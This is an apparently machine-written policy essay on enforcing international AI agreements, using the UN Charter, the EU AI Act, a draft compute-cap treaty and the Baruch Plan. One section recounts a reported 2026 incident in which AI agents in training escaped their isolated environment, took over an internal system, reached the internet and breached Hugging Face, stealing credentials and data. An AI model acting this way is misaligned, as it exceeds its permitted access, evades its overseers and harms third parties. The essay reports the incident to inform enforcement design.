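# Enforcing International AI Agreements: Standing Forces, Ad Hoc Coalitions and National Capacity

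## What enforcement means and what international AI bodies can do now

Enforcement in international law is anything states or an international body do to stop a breach or make the violator comply. Most treaties provide little enforcement. Governments report on their own compliance, other governments complain about breaches, and the violator loses some goodwill or trade. Since the Covenant of the League of Nations in 1919, agreements about war and weapons have gone further, using sanctions, blockades and occasionally armies. People who draft agreements on artificial intelligence now look there for precedents.

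Their drafts mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A small number of companies train these models by running very large computations in data centres full of specialised chips. A rule might cap the size of the computation, require outside testing before release, or forbid some kinds of research. Stopping someone who breaks the rule is harder than writing it, because an international body can have full legal authority to act against a violator and still have no inspectors, police or soldiers to send.

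### Five steps

Enforcement can be split into five steps, which different bodies can carry out. Detection means learning that a breach has happened or is under way. Determination is the formal finding that someone has broken a rule or that a threat to peace exists. Authorisation is the decision that permits or orders enforcement in a particular case. Execution is the enforcement action, such as an official sealing a server room, a bank freezing an account or a navy turning back a ship. Termination is the decision to stop enforcement.

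Suppose a treaty sets a compute threshold, a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that anyone may use to train one AI model, and creates an agency to monitor compliance. The agency's inspectors notice that a data centre in a member state draws far more power than its declared work needs. They obtain the logs, and the agency's board votes that the operator has exceeded the limit. The agency therefore has the powers of detection and determination. Under its statute, the board must then refer the case to the UN Security Council, which alone can order a shutdown. If the Council does so, somebody still has to enter the building and cut the power. Neither the agency nor the Council has anyone to send, so the task falls to the host government, which may be paying for the project. Better sensors would not solve this problem, because the agency had already detected the violation.

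Detection can also fail to lead to determination, because inspectors may be certain of a fact that the member states on the board would rather not vote on. Designers tend to neglect termination, but it affects whether a violator gives in, because a government that expects sanctions to continue after it complies has little reason to do so.

### Who carries out the order

Four arrangements for execution recur in the history of collective security and in proposals for AI.

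- A **standing force** consists of personnel whom the international body itself recruits, pays and commands, and it exists before any breach.
- **Earmarked contingents** are national units that governments promise to the body in advance. They stay under their own government until the body calls for them.
- An **ad hoc coalition** is a group of willing states that assembles after a breach to carry out one authorised operation.
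- **Delegated national capacity** leaves enforcement to states' own police, regulators, intelligence services or armed forces, which act under a general permission or duty.

These arrangements differ mainly in when a government can refuse to take part. Governments commit to a standing force when they create and fund it, although they can cut its funding later. They promise earmarked contingents in advance but may withhold them when called on. An ad hoc coalition forms only after a breach, so each state can consider the actual target and cost before it decides whether to join. Delegated national capacity handles ordinary cases well because the officials are already in place and know the law. It fails when the violator is the state whose officials would have to act, or a company that state wants to protect.

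An inspectorate, which checks compliance and reports breaches but cannot punish them, is compatible with all four. It handles detection and sometimes determination, and another body has to do the rest.

### What the UN Charter provides

The United Nations Charter of 1945 sets up the only worldwide system for ordering enforcement against a state. Article 2 forbids members to threaten or use force against one another and bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. A data centre on a state's own soil would normally count as one. But Article 2 makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to the peace and contains the articles most relevant here.

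Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council, a body of fifteen states, determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" and recommends or orders a response. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council has wide discretion. In 2014 it applied the phrase to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The text would not prevent it from applying the phrase to an AI project.

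Articles 41 and 42 cover authorisation. Under Article 41, the Council can order measures short of armed force, such as a full or partial cut in economic relations, transport and communications. The wording is old but broad enough to cover chip sales and network links. Under Article 42, the Council can use air, sea or land forces, including for a blockade. It need not try sanctions first if it considers that they "would be inadequate". Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions.

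Article 43 of the UN Charter was meant to give the Security Council forces to carry out its decisions. It describes a system of earmarked contingents, in which every member undertakes to make armed forces, assistance and facilities available when the Council calls for them. Special agreements were to fix the numbers, types, readiness and general location of the forces. No state has ever concluded such an agreement, because the Council's permanent members could not agree on what the forces should look like. Today, when the Council wants force used, it has to authorize willing states to use it.

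Under the Article 51 exception, a state may defend itself against an armed attack, alone or with allies, without anyone's authorisation. It may do so until the Council has taken the necessary measures, and it must report its actions to the Council immediately. A forbidden training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so a government that bombed a foreign data centre to stop one would need a much more ambitious legal argument.

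All of this is subject to the veto in Article 27. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, including those of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In practice, an abstention by a permanent member does not block a decision, but a vote against does. A party to a dispute must abstain from decisions on peaceful settlement, but not from enforcement decisions under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself. This is a serious defect for most subjects and nearly disqualifying for AI, because the leading developers are in the United States and China.

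The veto also affects how measures end, so drafters have to choose between two risks. If the Council imposes a measure without an expiry date, lifting it takes a new decision, which any permanent member can block. If the measure has an expiry date, it lapses unless the Council renews it, so any permanent member can end it prematurely by vetoing the renewal.

### What the UN can do about AI

Outside the European Union, no international AI body can order a company or a government to stop anything. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of experts who assess research on AI's risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments and others discuss policy. The Panel can affect what governments believe about AI in general, which is valuable, but it has no power to enter a laboratory or open a case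 against a developer.

On 21 September 2026 the Panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the statement. That summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that OpenAI ran.

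The UN's work on cyber security suggests that advice and dialogue may lead only to voluntary norms. An opinion article in The Indian Express, *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, recounts that a group of government experts first convened in 2004 and produced eleven norms of responsible state behaviour in 2015, which the General Assembly endorsed. The norms are still voluntary. The article proposes making a few AI duties binding from the start: independent testing above a compute threshold, incident reports within a fixed period, advance notice of large training runs, and proof that a developer can suspend a dangerous system. Most of these would strengthen detection. The last would make an order to suspend a system easier to execute, but who would give that order remains open.

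The Security Council is the obvious candidate, and it took up the subject on 23 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed its members and, as Aguirre recounts, called for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. An essay in IPS Journal complains that the only speaker from outside industry and government was Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, and that many members did not want the Council to intrude on the work of other UN agencies. A briefing falls far short of an Article 39 determination, because the Council can hold a briefing by a procedural vote that no member can veto, and the briefing imposes no duty on anyone.

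### The proposal for a new institution

Two days earlier, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had asked for something more permanent. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a short statement on the Finnish president's website. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to consider an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

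Verification is detection, and a finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold resembles a determination, although a developer could cross the threshold without breaking any rule. The institution would then call a meeting. The signatories do not propose that it authorise or execute anything. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that their statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

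Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The comparison also holds for the institution's limits, since the IAEA inspects and reports but leaves punishment to states and the Security Council.

The sponsors have not decided where the institution would sit. The Romanian outlet DCNews reports in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* that Stubb prefers a body inside the UN but wants to keep other options open, while Støre would like the G7 and the G20 to take up the matter. A G7 or G20 body would avoid the Security Council veto, but it would also lack the binding force of Article 25 of the UN Charter, so states outside the group would not have to obey it.

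### What followed in November 2026

Nine governments and nine companies then signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also known as the Paris Call and published by Government.nl, in Paris on 9 November. France and Britain signed this time, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google, Meta or xAI. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

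The signatories of the Paris Call promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository for findings that are not sensitive, and better sharing of incident reports. They will also explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The most concrete promise comes from the developers, who commit to fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. This contributes to execution, because a shutdown order is of little use if nobody has built the means to obey it. But the developers still decide when to use these mechanisms, and no outside body gains the right to order a shutdown. Compliance with safety standards falls under "competent national authorities", which makes the Paris Call a very loose form of delegated national capacity.

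*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacks enforcement power. The French presidency's communiqué gives neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions, according to *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026). Britain intends to pursue the subject during its 2027 G20 presidency.

Relying on national authorities also assumes that they exist. According to the IPS Journal essay, only a few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or sanction companies' behaviour in the market. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, cites a UN advisory body's review of the most prominent efforts at international AI governance, which found that the seven G7 countries were party to all of them and more than a hundred states were party to none. A developer that disliked the rules could move to any of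 many countries outside them, provided it could take its chips along.

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have kept to bilateral talks. In late September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compares the two official versions, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) covers a speech on 10 November in which the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the aims. The two sides expect to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and the channel will let each alert the other to serious incidents.

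The channel relies on self-reporting, so each government learns only what the other chooses to tell it. It may still help in a crisis, because a government could use it to explain an accident before its rival interprets it as an attack. But it contains no agreed rule that either side could break, so there is not yet any violation to determine or obligation to enforce. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping urged coordination on safety while Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Given Washington's position, any plan that needs an American vote in the Security Council cannot advance for now.

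### The exception: the European Commission

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, can take all five steps, but only against companies and only within the EU market. Its powers come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models.

The Commission can demand documents from a provider. If these do not settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. If it finds a breach, it can require the provider to comply. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, it can require measures to reduce that risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide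 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. A provider that refuses access for an evaluation can be fined for that alone. The Commission can also close a case by making the provider's commitments binding. The provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

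The Commission depends on the member states to collect a fine from a company that refuses to pay. A company that accepts the fine transfers the money, and one that challenges it in court pays provisionally or provides a financial guarantee in the meantime. If a company simply refuses, the Commission relies on Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which makes a Commission decision imposing a payment on a company enforceable in every member state. A national authority checks only that the document is authentic, then attaches an enforcement order. The country's ordinary debt-collection procedure then applies, up to the seizure of assets. Only the Court of Justice can suspend the process. The EU therefore also enforces through delegated national capacity, but national governments cannot reconsider the merits of the case. None of the other bodies working on AI has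 a comparable arrangement.

An Article 299 order has no force outside the Union, so the Commission's power over a foreign provider depends on the provider's assets in Europe and how much it wants European customers. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes and, in general, research and development done before a model reaches the market. The Act does not constrain a government that secretly trains a dangerous model for its own use.

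Even within those limits, a legal power has little effect unless someone uses it. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argued in September 2026 that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said the EU and the US government could hold the leading developers to account immediately by consistently enforcing existing European law and the laws against hacking. He is right that this would be faster, at least for companies that sell to the public and have assets within a regulator's reach.

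## Working out what would have to be stopped, and how quickly

Anyone designing an enforcement arrangement has to start with who might break the rules and how much time there would be to stop them. Fines and inspectors work against a company with customers and assets in Europe, which is about the easiest target. They would achieve little against the hardest, a nuclear-armed government that trains a model on one of its own military bases.

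### Four targets

If the developer is a company in a cooperating state, officials serve an order on the operator, whose engineers end the training job, cut off staff access and secure the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are in effect the model). If the engineers refuse, police can enter the building, the electricity company can disconnect it and a court can freeze the company's accounts. Seizing the machines is not enough, because anyone with a copy of the weights can carry on elsewhere.

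A secret project in a member state is harder to stop, partly because outsiders may not know whether the government is hiding it or has itself been deceived. If a company has hidden the project from its government, national police can close it as soon as someone finds it. If a ministry runs it, the police answer to the violator, so foreign inspectors have to reach the site, watch the exits, count the chips and read the logs before anyone deletes them. If they find a forbidden run, enforcement means moving the chips to a monitored site or destroying them under observation. The host government can obstruct each of these steps, and sanctions that might persuade it to cooperate usually take months to work.

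A project in a weak state outside the treaty almost certainly depends on imported chips, since very few countries can make them. The easiest way to stop it is therefore to intercept the chips at a port or customs shed, before the data centre exists. Once the chips are running, the host government might let foreign specialists shut the site down, perhaps in return for money. If it refuses, outsiders can cut its trade and network links, raid the building or bomb it. A modest military force would be most useful in this case. If the project instead rents its computing from a data centre in a member state, the owner can end the contract.

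Nobody can raid a data centre in a nuclear-armed state without risking a nuclear war. Other governments can withhold chips and chip-making machines, impose sanctions or try to sabotage the project with cyberattacks. Withholding chips does little to stop a data centre that already has them, and even less if the state can make its own. In practice, the state's government has to decide to stop, and outside pressure can only make that decision more attractive.

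### The MIRI draft agreement

A draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains enough numbers to test against these cases. Four members of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote its fifteen articles and commentary. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

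The United States and China form the core of the agreement as the only initial members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus and can admit others later. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, reviews training runs and coordinates inspections. The two powers are expected to draw in nearly every other state by offering access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, imposing sanctions.

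The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs a report in advance and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. Smaller runs need no permission. The draft also bans further training above 10²³ FLOP on models that existed before the agreement, because many of their weights are already public and can't be recalled.

Counting the operations performed in someone else's facility is difficult, so the draft also regulates the chips. It measures computing capacity in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared facility and monitored continuously. The monitoring could include resident inspectors, cameras and chips that the Council can deactivate remotely. States would have 120 days to locate all such clusters and move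 them into declared facilities. If everything else fails, the draft permits protective actions, which include sabotage and military force.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version from If Anyone Builds It, keeps the same thresholds and chip limit but has a council of fifteen states, which approves inspections by majority. The difference affects speed as well as fairness, because on a council of two that needs consensus, either government can delay an inspection indefinitely, including one of its own data centres.

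### How long a forbidden run takes

Breakout time is the time between the start of a prohibited project and its success. Nobody can calculate it for superintelligence, because nobody knows what success would require. But anyone can calculate how long a given number of chips needs to reach a compute threshold:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

An H100 chip can in theory perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a 16-bit number format. In real training, chips are idle much of the time, waiting for data or for other chips. At 40% utilisation, each does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one chip about 79 years, or a thousand chips about 29 days.

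| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP as Scher and colleagues calculate it | Finding the site, in their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2 years | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 hours | Easy |

Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume 50% utilisation and an 8-bit number format, which makes the chip about twice as fast. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. A cautious designer should still use them, because a violator in a hurry would also choose the faster format.

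Large sites would reach the banned level quickly, but they are easy to spot. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the power lines are visible in satellite images. Sixteen chips would fit in a back room but would need years to reach the banned level. The hardest size to police is around 1,000 chips, which draw less than a megawatt and reach the banned level within a month. At the draft's price they would cost some $31 million, which many companies and almost any government could afford.

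These times assume the chips work together. A violator who could link sixty rooms of 16 chips each would have nearly a thousand chips without any single room exceeding the limit. The draft counts linked chips as one cluster and restricts research into training methods that would work across scattered sites.

### The draft's deadlines against the clock

Under the draft, a state that suspects another of cheating sends it a notice. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and 5 days to explain itself. This is quick for arms control; the Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 10 days for a reply. If the explanation does not satisfy the accuser, it can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection of the suspected site. Once the Council calls for one, the host must open the site within 24 hours. During those hours, other states may monitor the site, and their officials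 may search people and vehicles that leave.

The full procedure therefore takes about six days, plus the time Washington and Beijing need to agree, which the draft does not limit. A state with credible evidence can request an inspection immediately, which saves the five days, but the Council must still deliberate.

A secret site with 10,000 chips would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two days before the explanation was due. On the faster assumptions it would finish in 28 hours, before the accused state had to acknowledge the notice. With 1,000 chips, the same six days would leave about three weeks to act, or less than one week on the faster assumptions. Few governments could agree on a military operation in that time, let alone mount one, so anyone who stops such a run will be someone who is already nearby and has permission.

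A much larger run would last far longer than the six days of procedure. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five hundred times the limit, would keep 100,000 chips busy for about 145 days (58 on the faster assumptions). But the procedure begins only when somebody becomes suspicious. If intelligence services took four months to notice the run, 25 of the 145 days would remain, and the inspectors would still have to gain access.

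Deadlines matter much less at declared sites, because monitoring is continuous and the technical body can order a pause in an approved run that shows worrying results. A government that wanted to cheat there would have to deceive the inspectors or expel them, and expelling them would alert everyone on the first day. With 100,000 chips, the government would still cross the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold that evening, but a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take five months, giving other states time to respond.

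Withdrawal raises the same problem, because a state must give 12 months' notice before it leaves, and that is long enough to complete that larger run twice. The draft therefore requires the state to surrender or disable its large clusters during that time. A state leaving to build superintelligence would have an obvious reason to refuse.

Scher and colleagues recognise that keeping the chips makes breakout quick. They write that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a breakout. They decided against this because the world would lose the use of the AI it already has, and because they are optimistic that monitoring and political will can make up for the shorter breakout time. That would be difficult, because every chip left in service shortens the time available to detect a breach, agree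 that it is one and send people to end it.

Practice would save some of that time. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ban above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also require each state to test an emergency plan regularly, for example by showing that it could halt a training run just before or just after the run crossed the limit. Such drills would be cheap, but they help only where the government wants the run stopped.

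### Why crossing the threshold is not the same as becoming dangerous

A developer that passes 10²⁴ FLOP has broken the draft's rule, but it may not have built anything dangerous. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed that level, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the point at which they expect danger. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They limit computation instead because it can be measured. Miotti likewise calls his thresholds "imperfect proxies".

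The safety margin shrinks as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in less than six years, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough for a result that takes 5 × 10²⁶ today. Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement about sevenfold. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods. It also lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the change needs the Council's approval.

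A violator can also start from a model that someone else has trained. The lower limit of 10²³ FLOP exists for this reason, but 10,000 chips would reach it in seven hours. Halting a training run does not stop anyone from running a dangerous model that already exists, so enforcers would have to reach every machine that holds a copy. The paper acknowledges this, which is why it calls for a halt before anyone trains such a model.

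So inspectors who arrive on the fourth day at a site with 10,000 chips will find that the run has already passed the threshold, but they may not be too late. The model is probably no more capable than many that companies already sell, and the inspectors can still seize the weights. The low threshold gives enforcers more time, but it also makes military force harder to justify politically. A government asked to bomb a data centre will want to know why the run inside is alarming when dozens of larger ones did no obvious harm. It will be much more willing to sanction a company or send inspectors.

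### An attack that was over before anyone knew whose it was

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how little warning a breach may give. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes what its agents did while the company was training and testing them:

- **By 26 May:** Agents found a way out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some of the forbidden access.
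- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about a cybersecurity test. The staff on call investigated and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **5–7 July:** OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system, rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and took credentials, private data and source code.
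- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- **19–20 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, connect its agents to the intrusion and begin to contain them.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had done most of the damage.

The break-in took less than three days, and OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents were responsible until a week after it ended. The discovery was partly luck. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The two companies had been investigating the same event separately.

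This is a serious difficulty for a treaty with deadlines. Under the MIRI draft, the 36 hours begin when one state notifies another, and a victim cannot send a notice until it knows which state to notify. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. In July, the two companies compared evidence and knew where the attack had come from four days after the disclosure. Two hostile governments might not share evidence, and one might retaliate against the wrong country in the meantime.

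Stopping the model also took longer than identifying it. OpenAI controlled the machines and had strong reasons to act quickly, but it found and shut down one more version of the model on 29 July, nine days after it traced the attack. Outside officials with a court order would probably not have been faster.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. The dates of the earlier warnings and the later shutdown therefore rest mainly on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI had little reason to invent the 27 June alert, because it reflects badly on the company.

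A compute threshold would not have given warning in July, because the agents did the damage during a test and not by exceeding a limit on training. OpenAI had the power to intervene. Two weeks before the break-in, its staff had an alert and could have recommended stopping the test, but they did not think it necessary. OpenAI now plans to specify which kinds of behaviour its staff must escalate and who may pause the work. A treaty could require every developer to do the same, and to suspend a test as soon as agents escape their isolated environment, without waiting to find out what they did outside it.

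## Deciding who may order enforcement

The MIRI draft's procedure takes about six days if everyone cooperates. If one government can block the vote, it can delay enforcement for as long as it wants. A designer should settle who may order enforcement before choosing who carries it out, because soldiers who can reach a data centre in two days are useless if a single member can stop their deployment.

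The decision rule also determines what the force must be able to do. If five governments can each veto action against themselves, the force will not need to be able to act against them and can be much smaller. Planners who design the force before settling the decision rule may pay for capabilities it will never be authorized to use.

### Unanimity and the veto

The Council of the League of Nations needed a unanimous vote for most decisions, and sometimes that included the vote of the accused state. In September 1931 Japanese troops began to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China. On 24 October thirteen members of the Council voted to give Japan about three weeks to withdraw. Japan voted against, which was enough to defeat the resolution, and its army went on to take the whole region.

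The UN Charter cut to five the number of governments that can block a decision alone. This was an improvement, because the Security Council could now act against any state that no permanent member wanted to protect. The Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq four days after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. But the five can shield their friends as well as themselves. In 1946 the United States proposed a mechanism to prevent powerful states from doing this, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) concludes from the nuclear record that AI governance needs one.

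### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways to control atomic energy and eliminate atomic weapons. Only the United States had the bomb. In March a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, delivered a plan to Dean Acheson, the US under-secretary of state. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, shaped most of it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

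The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, explains that they gave up because they did not think inspectors could provide security while nations ran their own atomic plants. They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium and run every dangerous plant.

The consultants' plan included no police and no procedure for punishing anyone. It relied on warning time. A government that wanted bombs would have to seize the Authority's plants on its territory, which everyone would notice, and would then need many months to make weapons. The consultants wanted the danger signals to come early enough for other nations, "alone or in concert", to respond. They also wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles around the world, so that a government that seized its share would know its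 rivals could do the same. Nobody orders enforcement in this design, and each state sees the same signal and decides for itself what to do.

The consultants also noted that if the plan collapsed halfway, the American plants would still be in the United States, leaving the country in "a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", according to Atomic Archive's text. This was meant to reassure the American government, though it probably gave the Soviet government little comfort.

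President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. In his speech to the Commission on 14 June, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives in full, Baruch kept the Authority but added penalties. He wanted the treaty to fix them for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or interfering with its work. He also suggested holding individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. Since the UN Charter let any of the five permanent members veto punishment, he asked for an exception: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

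He estimated that a government that seized a plant could have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He thought this breakout time was too short for a long debate in the Security Council. A forbidden AI training run may take only weeks, which would leave even less time for debate.

Baruch wanted the penalties to be "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible", but he did not say who would carry them out. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the promise of swift punishment added nothing to the treaty and was almost certain to make the Soviet Union refuse it. He had a point, because although the clause might have worked against a small country, punishing the Soviet Union would have meant war, and a government willing to fight one would not wait for a vote.

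The two governments disagreed just as sharply over whether disarmament or international control should come first. Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946). Gromyko wanted a treaty to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and destroy the existing ones. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. This plan relied entirely on delegated national capacity, so the Soviet police would have been responsible for arresting anyone who built a bomb for their own government.

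On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan. nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) attributes the refusal to the voting arrangements. The Authority would not be subordinate to the Security Council and would decide by majority vote, and the United States had the majority. Gromyko was right about the majority, since Poland was the only other member of the twelve-nation Commission that usually voted with Moscow. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reports that many delegates who applauded Baruch's speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

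On 30 December 1946, the Commission voted 10–0 for a report based on Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Under the report, no government could use a veto to obstruct the control agency, according to a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* says that the agency would report a serious violation to the treaty's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council, and that a grave one might give states the right to defend themselves. So even without the veto, the last resort was for states to act on their own, much as Lilienthal's consultants had assumed.

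The report then went to the Security Council, where the veto still applied, and eighteen months of negotiation achieved little. The Commission's third report was on the agenda of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) on 16 June. Six days later, nine of the Council's eleven members voted to approve the majority's plan. The Soviet Union vetoed it, and tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

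### Why the plan failed, and what AI researchers make of it

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons for AI in nuclear history. These works disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the failure to the growing hostility of the early Cold War, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

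Soviet records suggest a less hopeful explanation for the Soviet refusal. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of documents on the Soviet response, shows Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov paying close attention to their position at the UN, but not necessarily believing an agreement was possible or even desirable. If they did not want one, better voting rules would not have changed their minds, and the veto clause mainly gave Gromyko a respectable reason to refuse.

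This seems the most likely explanation, because the two sides disagreed about much more than the veto. Even without Baruch's clause, the plan would have put a foreign authority in charge of Soviet uranium mines while the Americans kept their bombs for the time being. According to the same New Zealand paper, the Soviet Union later offered to let the ban and the controls begin at the same time, but it still rejected the majority's proposals. A fairer offer in 1946 might have succeeded, but Stalin already had a bomb programme under way and little reason to trust an authority in which his rivals could outvote him.

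Boudreaux and colleagues draw the lesson for AI that a proposal locking in one country's lead will look unfair to that country's rivals. They note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They do not expect a similar AI agreement until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would be. The MIRI draft at least avoids Baruch's mistake on this point. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal, which should make it more acceptable in Beijing but less acceptable in Washington.

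Zaidi and Dafoe find some encouragement in the same history, because between 1944 and 1951 governments frightened by the bomb seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive. A designer might therefore want a complete draft ready before the next scare, including its voting rules, which are easy to leave out. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites the Atomic Development Authority as a precedent for a body that would hold advanced AI and share access to it, but does not discuss who would have voted on punishment.

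### Taking the vote to the General Assembly

A government facing a veto in the Security Council can try to move the vote to another body. In June 1950, the Council was able to recommend military help for South Korea only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. After he returned in August, the United States turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 3 November, the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5.

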